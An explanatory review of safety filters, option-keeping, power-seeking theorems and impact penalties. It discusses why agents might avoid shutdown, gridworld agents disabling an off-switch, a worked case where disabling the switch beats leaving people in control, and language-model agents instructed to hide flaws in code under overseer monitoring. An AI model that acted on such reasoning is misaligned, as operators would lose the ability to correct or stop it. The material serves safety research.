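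They then trained a simulated drone to fly past an obstacle using a laser scanner. The width and position of the obstacle changed from run to run, so the drone could not memorise a route. They tested each version on 100 layouts.

| Reward during training | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| With empowerment, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
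| With empowerment, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| With empowerment, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The most cautious drone spent 86 per cent less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the navigation-only drone, but took 16 per cent longer to get past it.

The difference between 82 and 99 successes is too large to explain by chance in the choice of layouts, but the difference between 82 and 89 could easily be chance. Training also involves chance, and Daubt and Redder report no significance tests. Their only baseline was the same learning algorithm without empowerment. That agent had some reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ended the run and any further reward, but it received no specific penalty for flying close to walls. Without a comparison against such a penalty, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from measuring reachable volume and how much from keeping a distance.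 Daubt and Redder leave comparisons with other safety methods and tests on real drones to future work.

### When it is too late to brake

Control engineers start from a failure set, the states a system must never enter, such as contact with a wall. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that a system that has not yet failed may already have no way to avoid failing, so checking at each step that the robot is outside the failure set is not enough. Engineers therefore use the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some course of action avoids failure for ever.

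Suppose the hospital robot is travelling at 2 metres per second towards a wall, in a corridor too narrow to turn in. It can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives the stopping distance as v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so the robot needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres. From 3 metres away it can stop in time. From 1.5 metres away, even at full braking, it will hit the wall one second later at 1 metre per second. A log of collisions would be empty during that second, although the crash was already unavoidable.

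Suppose that every tenth of a second the robot chooses whether to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, hold its speed or brake fully. An action is safe if the robot can still stop in time afterwards. If it holds its speed, it moves 0.2 metres forward and then takes 2 metres to stop, so it needs 2.2 metres in all. If it accelerates, it moves 0.205 metres forward and then takes 2.205 metres to stop, so it needs 2.41 metres.

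| Distance to the wall at 2 m/s | Safe actions |
|---|---|
| 3 m | Speed up, hold speed, brake |
| 2.3 m | Hold speed, brake |
| 2.1 m | Brake |
| 1.5 m | None |

A robot runs out of safe actions before it crashes. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, measure safety by the number of safe actions the robot has left. Their example is a spaceship hovering over a planet where gravity is stronger near the ground. The ship can fire its thrusters at either of two strengths or let itself fall. At one height only one of these actions can save the ship, and one level lower none can, even though it has not yet crashed.

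The example shows why constraints need flexibility. The robot can keep obeying a rule such as "never touch the wall" only if it always keeps the option of stopping in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that breaks no constraint today can make a later failure unavoidable. Constraining the robot also preserves its flexibility, since it can keep the option of braking only by giving up the option of driving at full speed all the way to the wall.

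This argument only supports keeping at least one safe option, which is a much weaker requirement than keeping as many options as possible. A robot bolted to the floor cannot go anywhere but will never drive into a wall, while a robot sliding down a wide ramp towards a staircase may have hundreds of possible paths that all end in a fall.

The kernel is also only as accurate as the model behind it. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, its stopping distance doubles to 4 metres, and a robot 3 metres from the wall can no longer avoid hitting it. The robot must leave more room for people because they move. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, under which the distance between a robot and a person must allow for the robot's reaction time, its braking and the person's own movement. If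 the hospital robot takes half a second to react, it travels 1 metre before braking and 2 metres while braking. In those 2.5 seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 4 metres. The robot therefore has to start reacting at least 7 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error.

### Filters that intervene as late as possible

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any that would be dangerous. A least restrictive filter replaces a command only if it would take the system out of the viability kernel. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes a version that calculates a safety value for each state. While the value is positive, the filter passes the ordinary controller's commands through unchanged. When the value reaches zero, at the edge of the safe region, the filter applies the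 safest available control instead. For the hospital robot moving at 2 metres per second, the filter would not interfere at 3 metres from the wall and would brake fully at 2 metres.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a perfect least restrictive filter can eventually learn to perform as well as the best policy that never fails, although engineers have often assumed that such filters make a robot worse at its job. The filter turns whatever the agent tries into safe behaviour, so the agent cannot outperform the best safe policy, but it can match that policy because the filter leaves it unchanged. A stricter filter might block the best safe policy, which is why permissiveness matters. Requiring safety can still lower performance, since an unsafe policy might have scored higher.

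Filters are approximations in practice, and Oh and colleagues report that the standard exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions. Their simulated car had more than 40 dimensions of sensor data, so they trained neural networks to estimate which states were safe. A filter that relied on these estimates alone allowed some violations. Another filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the agents' final scores matched or beat those of agents without a filter.

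Stopping is one backup manoeuvre, a known escape the filter can fall back on. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three filters of this kind by the set of states in which each leaves the controller's command unchanged. This set measures how much freedom a robot keeps under a constraint. In one simulation, a robot had to get down a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge along the way was a pocket in the side wall.

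One filter, model predictive shielding, let the robot continue only if it could go on for a tenth of a second and then retreat safely. It left the controller in charge 55.3 per cent of the time, but the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached the goal. A filter based on control barrier functions, which adjusts commands to keep the backup manoeuvre available, left the controller in charge 28.8 per cent of the time, and the robot again failed to reach the goal. A third filter, gatekeeper, checked whether the robot could safely continue for up to ten seconds before needing its backup. This let the robot wait for the obstacle to pass and then head for the goal, with the controller in charge 87.5 per cent of the time. The percentages are averages over only five trials, but the results show that a filter can block a safe plan because it doesn't check far enough ahead.

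Computer scientists call a similar device a shield when the system has discrete states and actions. A classical shield blocks any action that could make failure unavoidable and allows all others, so it keeps the agent safe while restricting it as little as possible. On a slippery floor, though, almost every action may carry a tiny risk, so a classical shield may block nearly all of them. Designers can instead tolerate a small probability of failure. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the tolerated risk determines how far a shield keeps an agent from lava.

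Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can in general be both safe and maximally permissive once designers accept some risk. Suppose a robot is equally likely to reach junction A or junction B. Each junction has a harmless turn and a turn that ends in a crash, and the designers accept a crash probability of at most one half. A robot that takes the dangerous turn at only one of the junctions, whether A or B, stays within that limit. But a shield that allows both dangerous turns would also allow a robot that takes the dangerous turn whichever junction it reaches, and that robot always crashes. The shield therefore has to block at least one of the dangerous turns, which interferes with a robot whose behaviour was acceptable.

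Heck and colleagues propose shields that could not allow any further policy without breaking the guarantee. There are usually many such shields, and each preserves different options. Once designers accept some risk, restricting a system as little as possible no longer determines which behaviours it keeps.

### Keeping more than one way out

A least restrictive filter lets a robot lose all but one of its safe options. At 2.1 metres from the wall, the hospital robot can only brake, and a fault in its brakes would cause a crash. A robot that keeps several safe options has some protection against its own errors.

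Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied this by rewarding agents for the entropy of their actions as well as for the task. A parameter called the temperature sets the entropy's weight. In a small grid with a cliff, the researchers fenced off the edge so that an agent beside it had only three actions, which limited the entropy it could earn there. Agents with higher temperatures kept further from the edge but took longer to reach the target.

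They also trained agents to balance a pendulum and control a one-legged hopping robot, using penalties for failure in place of a fence. They then added random disturbances to the agents' actions, and agents trained at higher temperatures could withstand stronger ones. In these tests each agent always took its single most likely action, so it benefited from having room to manoeuvre without behaving randomly.

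Too much weight on entropy caused problems. Some hopping robots learned to stand still, which Massiani and colleagues call arguably the most robust behaviour, but a robot that stands still fails at its task. In the grid without a fence, a high enough temperature made the entropy reward outweigh any fixed penalty for falling off the cliff, so the policy became less safe. Rewarding flexibility helped the agent obey the constraint only while the penalty for breaking it outweighed the reward for flexibility.

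### Reachable places that are harmful

Reachable volume, like a count of cells in a maze, does not distinguish harmful states from harmless ones. *C-STEP* excludes trajectories that end in a crash and counts all the remaining space equally. Suppose the hospital robot can reach 4 square metres from an ordinary corridor and 8 from a spot beside the open doors of an operating theatre. With c at 1, the logarithm in its reward rises from 1.39 to 2.08. At the same distance from its target, its reward would be 50 per cent higher for waiting beside the theatre, where it could enter while a patient is inside.

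Designers have to supply the failure set for viability kernels and filters. Heim and colleagues note that it can be defined arbitrarily, and Oh and colleagues take it as given in their proof. If the designers add the theatre to the set, a filter will keep the robot out, and the C-STEP simulator could treat entering the theatre like a crash. This is easy when someone can mark the location of the harm on a floor plan. *Human-AI Safety* gives a harder example, a conversation in which an AI system should specify a microwave-safe bowl. To correct the advice in time, a filter would have to predict what the person will do with it and recognise the result as harmful.

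## Why keeping options open can mean avoiding shutdown

A robot that keeps room to brake is easier to stop safely, but one that keeps as many options as possible has a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would remove them all. Some AI researchers have long suspected that highly capable agents would resist shutdown and gather resources whatever their goals, because staying switched on and having resources help with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of it into theorems about how many goals favour keeping options open.

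### Averaging over possible goals

Turner and colleagues represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward that any policy can expect to collect from state s under that goal, with later rewards discounted by γ. POWER averages this quantity over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The factor in front stops POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

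Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off or carry on and choose one of three jobs, which it will then do permanently. Shutdown and the three jobs each have an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Once switched off, the agent has no choices left and its expected reward is 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. If it carries on, it can choose the job with the highest reward. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so its POWER is 3/4. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so carrying on is the better choice three times in four.

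The argument doesn't depend on uniform draws. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, can go to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the jobs gets it in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version by swapping labels. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the first job turns every assignment that makes shutdown the best outcome into one that makes the first job best, so each assignment that favours shutdown has a partner that favours carrying on. Assignments that make one of the other two jobs best also favour carrying on, and they have no partner that favours shutdown. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour a choice, they mean that, for any given reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that choice as favour the alternative.

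"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies its result to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is left on the "game over" screen for ever, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns of play. Most ways of rewarding those patterns make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of these rewards are very different from the game's actual score.

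### What the theorems assume

The theorems cover agents that know exactly how their environment works, observe its full state and follow an optimal policy in a world with finitely many states. They also require a symmetry in which the outcomes of the smaller choice match some of the outcomes of the larger one after relabelling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can break this match.

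The shutdown result also assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over the indefinite future, which corresponds to γ = 1. To see why patience matters, suppose the agent must spend one step in a waiting room, which has its own random reward, before it can start a job. The chance that carrying on is optimal is then 1/2 + γ/4. This is 3/4 for a fully patient agent (γ = 1) but only 1/2 for one that cares only about the next step (γ = 0).

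Full knowledge is also a strong assumption. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy always picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER based on the policies an agent can actually find. In their example with five final states and uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that chooses at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. Like empowerment, this version of POWER can rise through learning alone.

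Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorems to agents that are not optimal. It covers "retargetable" decision procedures, which a change in some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect from one outcome to another. For example, an agent that always chooses the worst of the four outcomes avoids shutdown exactly as often as an optimal one, because the worst outcome, like the best, is one of the three jobs three times in four.

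Turner also proves that the tendency grows stronger as more power is at stake. With nine jobs instead of three, the system would have to carry on to reach the best outcome in nine cases out of ten. But the argument does not apply to a program that stops whenever someone presses a button, whatever its reward function, because such a program is not retargetable in this respect.

### How POWER relates to empowerment

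Empowerment and POWER always agree on which state is better in the simplest case, where an agent can reliably reach any of N final outcomes. Its empowerment E is then log₂ N bits. With uniform rewards, its POWER is N/(N + 1), or 2^E/(2^E + 1), which rises as E rises. A choice of three jobs gives 1.58 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.75, and a choice of six gives 2.58 bits and 0.86.

Two environments can give a robot the same empowerment but different POWER, so empowerment may not set similar bounds on POWER in general. Suppose a robot picks one of two corridors and then enters one of two wards. In one building each corridor leads to its own ward, and in another each corridor leads to both wards. The robot can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons in both buildings. But it can choose the better corridor and the better ward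 independently only in the second building. With uniform rewards, its best total averages 1.33 there, compared with 1.23 in the first building.

Turner and colleagues use an example with this structure to argue that empowerment can fail to reflect how present actions affect later choices. They suggest that a version based on whole trajectories might fix this. That version would assign 1 bit to the two routes through the first building and 2 bits to the four routes through the second.

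POWER depends on the chosen distribution of rewards, and it can be high because of luck rather than control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes this objection with the example of a state that brings high reward whatever the agent does. For example, if the distribution always gives shutdown a reward of 1, an agent that is off has a POWER of 1 and an empowerment of zero.

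Empowerment does not depend on an agent's goals, but some inequalities link it to success. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, cite a result that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on an agent's average reward when rewards are spread uniformly across states. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, start from a person's chance of attaining each goal on a list if they pursued it. If the person could attain any of four separate goals with certainty, an observer could tell from the result which one they had pursued. That information can only have come through the person's actions, so their empowerment is at least log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

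A person can have high empowerment without being able to affect their goals. In one example, a person has three steps, and at each step can flip one of seven switches or do nothing. This gives 9 bits of empowerment, but none of the switches affects any of the person's four goals. A different setting of the same system gives only 3.70 bits but makes every goal attainable.

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

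Counting reward functions does not show how likely a real system is to have one of them. Turner and colleagues accept this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that the paper's results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In his thesis, Turner goes further and concludes that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction".

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them, which matter only if training could easily have produced them. He imagines someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that most rearrangements of the person's values favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Similarly, if training makes shutdown the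 best outcome nine times in ten for the agent with three jobs, it will accept shutdown nine times in ten, however many jobs are available.

This objection is a sound reason not to read the count as a forecast, but it doesn't settle how reliably training can produce the intended goals. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, partly because language models show good moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. But Turner argues in his thesis that an AI system may know what people want and still pursue something else. An answer in a conversation is also weak evidence about what an agent would do with real tools.

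Thorstad also questions the theorems' method of counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has five states and there are still three jobs, the best of the eight outcomes is in Dreamland five times in eight, so the counting argument predicts that most goals favour going there. If this is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland's states alike, then counting states was already a poor guide.

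A defender can reasonably reply that the agent's design determines which states it distinguishes, so a critic cannot add more at will. But then someone has to examine how a real system represents its situation before applying the theorem to it, because the representation can change the result completely. For example, if each state includes a record of all past actions, and the same number of actions is available everywhere, even after shutdown, then independent rewards give every state the same POWER.

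Another worry is that the theorems are true by definition. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's warning that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. The usefulness of POWER is not quite a tautology, because the action that leads to more POWER is not always the one more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3 because the first is a detour for most goals.

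Tarsney asks how much of the idea holds without assuming a particular kind of reward or environment. He compares choices by the probability distributions over outcomes that each lets an agent bring about. If one choice offers every distribution that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to take the first. Survival usually meets this condition, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. Similarly, if the agent with three jobs could still switch itself off later, carrying on would keep all four outcomes available.

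Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of choices by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the veto, which avoids that outcome for certain, while the boost avoids it only five times in six. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the boost, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. So neither choice gives more power in a sense that would predict both agents' behaviour.

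Tarsney expects the theory to be more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be worrying.

Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking control of humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza together and each would accept anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want incompatible things and will not defer, as when operators want to switch off an agent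 whose goals favour staying on.

### Whether valuing options would restrain an agent

Some writers on AI alignment forums argue instead that valuing options would make a capable agent safer. They reason that the agent cannot foresee what it will need, or even what it will value after modifying itself, so it should keep many options open. It would then have its own reasons to avoid irreversible actions and coercion. It would also want to preserve humanity, because people produce ideas and inventions that it might later want. If this is right, designers might not need to specify human values at all.

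According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping options open, and argues that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Suppose the agent in the shutdown example has to choose before it learns what the four outcomes are worth. Shutdown is worth 1/2 on average and carrying on is worth 3/4, so the agent carries on every time. When it knew the rewards in advance, it chose shutdown one time in four, so uncertainty about its future goals has made it less likely to do so.

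Now suppose that people, if left alone, would invent two more jobs, which raises the value of carrying on to 5/6. With probability p, they will also switch the agent off before it can benefit. Leaving them in control is worth 5/6 − p/3, and getting rid of them is worth 3/4, so the agent does better to leave them in control if p is below 1/4. But disabling the switch and otherwise leaving people free to invent things is worth the full 5/6, which is better than leaving them in control whenever p is above zero. In this example, valuing options gives the agent a reason to let people keep inventing, but no reason to let them keep control of the switch.

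The argument for restraint is that an agent trying to keep its own options open has reason to preserve everyone's. This holds only where other people's options add to the agent's. Proponents accept that this would protect people only as long as they kept creating new possibilities, and that nobody yet knows how to measure everyone's options in total.

Uncertainty about what its operators want could instead make an agent accept shutdown. If the agent aims to do what they want, it can treat their pressing the shutdown button as evidence that shutdown is best. This requires the agent to care about what its operators want, which the argument from options was supposed to make unnecessary. Designers can also try to directly counter the tendency to avoid shutdown, as Turner does in his thesis by penalising an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals.

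## Penalties for closing off or gaining options

Safety filters for robots need a list of states to avoid, but nobody can list everything an agent might ruin in an ordinary room. Designers can instead use an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's reward according to how much the agent has changed what it can still bring about. If the penalty works, an agent crossing a room will walk round a vase even if nobody told it to avoid vases.

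Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, preferred a penalty to a ban on irreversible changes, because some tasks require them. For example, an agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the loss of the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not make up for breaking it.

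### A box in a corner

Suppose the 5-by-5 grid also contains a box, which the agent can push but not pull. A state now consists of the positions of the agent and the box, so there are 25 × 24 = 600 states. While the box is away from the walls, the agent can reach all of them. Once the box touches a wall, the agent can no longer get behind it to push it away, so the box can only slide along that wall. This leaves 5 × 24 = 120 reachable states. If the box is in a corner, it cannot move, and only 24 states remain reachable.

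Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is a baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. In a discounted version, states that take longer to reach count for less. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count. If the box is in the open in the baseline, pushing it against a wall gives a penalty of (600 − 120)/600 = 0.80, and pushing it into a corner gives 0.96.

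Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and which it does not have to pursue. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The absolute value makes gains count as much as losses. The agent then maximises

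R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task, λ sets how cautious the agent is, and Scale(s) is usually the total of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter.

Suppose each auxiliary goal gives every cell a random value between 0 and 1, and rewards the agent with the value of the cell where the box ends up. If the box can reach n cells, the highest value among them averages n/(n + 1), as it did for the agent choosing among jobs. The agent can therefore expect a reward of 25/26 with the box in the open, 5/6 with it against a wall and 1/2 with it in a corner.

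| Where the box ends up | Unreachability of the baseline | Relative reachability | AUP penalty per goal, before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against one wall | 1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| In a corner | 1 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

Unreachability, an older measure, records only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the box touches a wall, so it gives the agent no reason to stop there. Krakovna and colleagues note that it likewise penalises breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. The other two measures rank the corner as worse than the wall, but AUP separates them much more sharply, because five cells usually include a fairly good one.

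Penalising a fall in empowerment would miss some side effects, because an agent can lose one set of options and gain another of the same size. For example, an agent can reach 120 states when a box is stuck to the left wall, and 120 completely different states when the box is stuck to the right wall. Empowerment over a long enough horizon is the same for both positions, but the states differ, so relative reachability between the positions is 0.20.

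In Krakovna and colleagues' box test, an agent could reach the goal fastest by pushing a box into a corner, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. The researchers scored its behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (best possible) and hid the score from the agent. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable-utility penalty scored close to 1, while those with an unreachability penalty or no penalty scored 0.

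### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can itself create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a conveyor belt that carried sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with relative reachability or the attainable-utility penalty took it off the belt and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

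The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. It solves the sushi problem, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can lead an agent to undo its own useful work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that was carrying it to destruction. The vase was broken in the inaction baseline, so keeping it intact brought a penalty at every later step. Agents using discounted relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

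The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is therefore penalised once for lifting the vase, and putting it back does not cancel the penalty. Relative reachability and the attainable-utility penalty both did well with this baseline in all three tests. However, Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight of each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. The results therefore show each penalty at its best, and designers outside a gridworld have no such score to use for tuning.

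A stepwise comparison can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and from then on its destruction is part of the baseline. Both teams therefore simulate several steps of doing nothing after the action and compare the result with what would have happened without the action, which requires a model of the world. The stepwise comparison also gives the agent no reason to undo its own effects. If the hospital robot opens a fire door to get through, the open door becomes the new default, and the robot gains nothing by closing it.

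Doing nothing is not always safe, either. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road, and doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Compared with that outcome, spilling coffee in the car would incur no penalty. Despite these problems, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to judge performance against a different reference point, which is how well an agent would do if it always handed the decision to a human.

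### Why gains count too

An agent that is about to be shut down can increase its options by preventing the shutdown. Penalising lost options alone does not discourage this, so Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses. They compared versions of AUP in five small gridworlds, where agents received a reward of 1 for completing a task and a hidden penalty of 2 for causing a side effect.

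| Penalty | Keeps box out of corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Does not put rescued vase back | Does not block a passing pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, nine steps ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, one step ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
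| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The one-step version failed the off-switch test because the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch before shutdown. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can expect a total of 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and expect 249. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. Agents that looked nine steps ahead did not have this problem, but they had a perfect model of their world.

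The agents used 30 random auxiliary goals, though five were enough in further trials. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to pursue one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to pursue others. When λ was above 1, agents never reached their task's goal, because doing so ended the run and with it their ability to pursue any auxiliary goal.

Counting gains can also discourage useful work, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the box is sliding towards the corner and the agent has one last chance to stop it. Relative reachability does not penalise stopping it, but AUP gives a penalty of 0.46 per goal, the same as for sending a box from the open into the corner. After scaling, the penalty for stopping the box is larger, at 0.92 against 0.48, because the agent can attain less if it does nothing, which makes Scale smaller.

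The rescue incurs a large penalty only because the chance to make it would disappear. If the agent could stop the box just as well later, its attainable utility would already include doing so, and acting now would change little. Ordinary repairs therefore incur only a small penalty, but for the same reason the penalty protects less against power-seeking. If a robot could take the hospital's master key at any time, its attainable utility already reflects what it could do with the key, so taking it adds little to the penalty. Turner acknowledges that his thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

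### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test than these small grids. Its environment is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The paper noted that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could cope with large, changing worlds. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which means 360,000 pairs even for the box on the 5-by-5 grid, and SafeLife has billions of states.

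*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) made AUP workable in such environments by using a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty. That task was to create grey cells in marked areas or to remove red ones. The task reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the final green pattern differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

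AUP caused fewer side effects than the same learning algorithm without a penalty in all four tests. On the easiest grey-cell task, it caused 28 per cent as many and earned slightly more reward. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63 per cent as many but earned less reward. On the red-cell task, it caused about 75 per cent as many and earned similar reward. In a world where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39 per cent as many and earned 111 per cent of the reward.

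A much simpler method, which penalised agents for every cell that differed from its starting value, matched or beat AUP on side effects in the three static worlds, though its agents earned less reward. In the changing world, they usually earned nothing. AUP's advantage was therefore clearest where the world changed independently of the agent.

The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. In separate trials, the agent faced a new level every episode, and AUP still caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised algorithm. But with a high enough penalty the agent stopped moving, and adding auxiliary goals did not improve results as it had in the small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of many goals at once, which would explain why one arbitrary goal was enough.

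These experiments used small networks that learned a single game from scratch, while many current agents are language models that write software and use online services. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures as still limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require an agent's surroundings to be observable.

### Penalties for language-model agents

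In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the AUP penalty but change its inputs. They point out that AUP requires calculating the best attainable reward for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to set λ, and does not guarantee any particular rate of violations. In their method, several overseers, such as smaller language models, score each action the main agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious default action.

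The method adjusts λ during use. After each action, it subtracts a target rate from the loss, which here is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe action, multiplies the result by a step size and adds it to λ. With a target of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.09 after a violation and falls by 0.01 after a safe action, so the changes cancel out when one action in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below the target, provided that the default action is always safe and the overseers score every other action differently from it.

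One test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labelled ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options. Over ten runs of one game, the violation rate was 21.5 per cent without a penalty and 10.9 per cent with a 10 per cent target. Average reward fell only from 54 to 49, compared with 35 for an agent that always took the safest action.

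The loss in performance was greater in a test on 300 software tasks, where the main agent sometimes had instructions to hide flaws in its work. A 5 per cent target reduced the share of flawed solutions from 55 to 5 per cent, but also reduced the share of tasks solved from 29 to 14.3 per cent. Always choosing the most basic solution solved 12 per cent of tasks.

These overseers judged qualities such as harm and honesty, or looked for suspicious code, so the penalty no longer measured options. The default in the games was the action with the fewest violations, which assumes that someone can already recognise violations. Overman and Bayati also say that controlling an average rate does not suit extremely rare catastrophes. An irreversible loss of options may be such a catastrophe.

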